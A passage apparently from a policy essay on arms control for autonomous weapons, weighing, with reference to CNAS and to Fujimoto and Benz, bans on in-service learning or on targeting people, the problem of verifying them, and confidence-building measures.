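By these standards, a ban on all autonomous weapons has poor prospects. The weapons have high military value, many countries can build them from civilian parts, and armies already use some of them. CNAS likewise thinks a ban on all military uses of AI is probably infeasible, but sees some potential in limits on specific uses.

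Like the ban on blinding lasers, a ban on learning after deployment would require armies to give up little. They could still install retrained versions, but outsiders could not see whether a weapon was also learning in service, in violation of the ban. CNAS says that weapons states can develop in secret may need a formal verification regime, and software is easier to hide than poison gas. States might comply while learning in service offers no great advantage, and abandon the ban in a war where the enemy changes its drones every two weeks.

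A ban on weapons that target people would have a clearer subject, and the public could easily understand it. Armies would have to give up more, though, because many of their targets are soldiers on foot. Investigators could check the target profiles in captured weapons, as they apparently did in Zaporizhzhia, where the data was unencrypted. They would learn much less from encrypted data.

Fujimoto and Benz suggest it may be too early for AI arms control. They point to Cold War confidence-building measures, which reduced risk through openness and cooperation without setting limits on weapons. States could, for example, describe how they test autonomous weapons or warn each other before exercises. CNAS notes that non-binding and even unspoken agreements have sometimes restrained states, and that successful limits can make later ones easier. The ban on cluster munitions probably benefited from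 the earlier ban on landmines. A modest instrument from the expert group could therefore be useful even if it is not binding.

CNAS stresses that restraint in war depends heavily on the fear of reprisal. An army can retaliate for a violation only if it notices one. Soldiers can recognise a gas attack, but after a drone strike they cannot tell whether the target was selected by an operator, a written rule or a learned policy that had changed since its last inspection.
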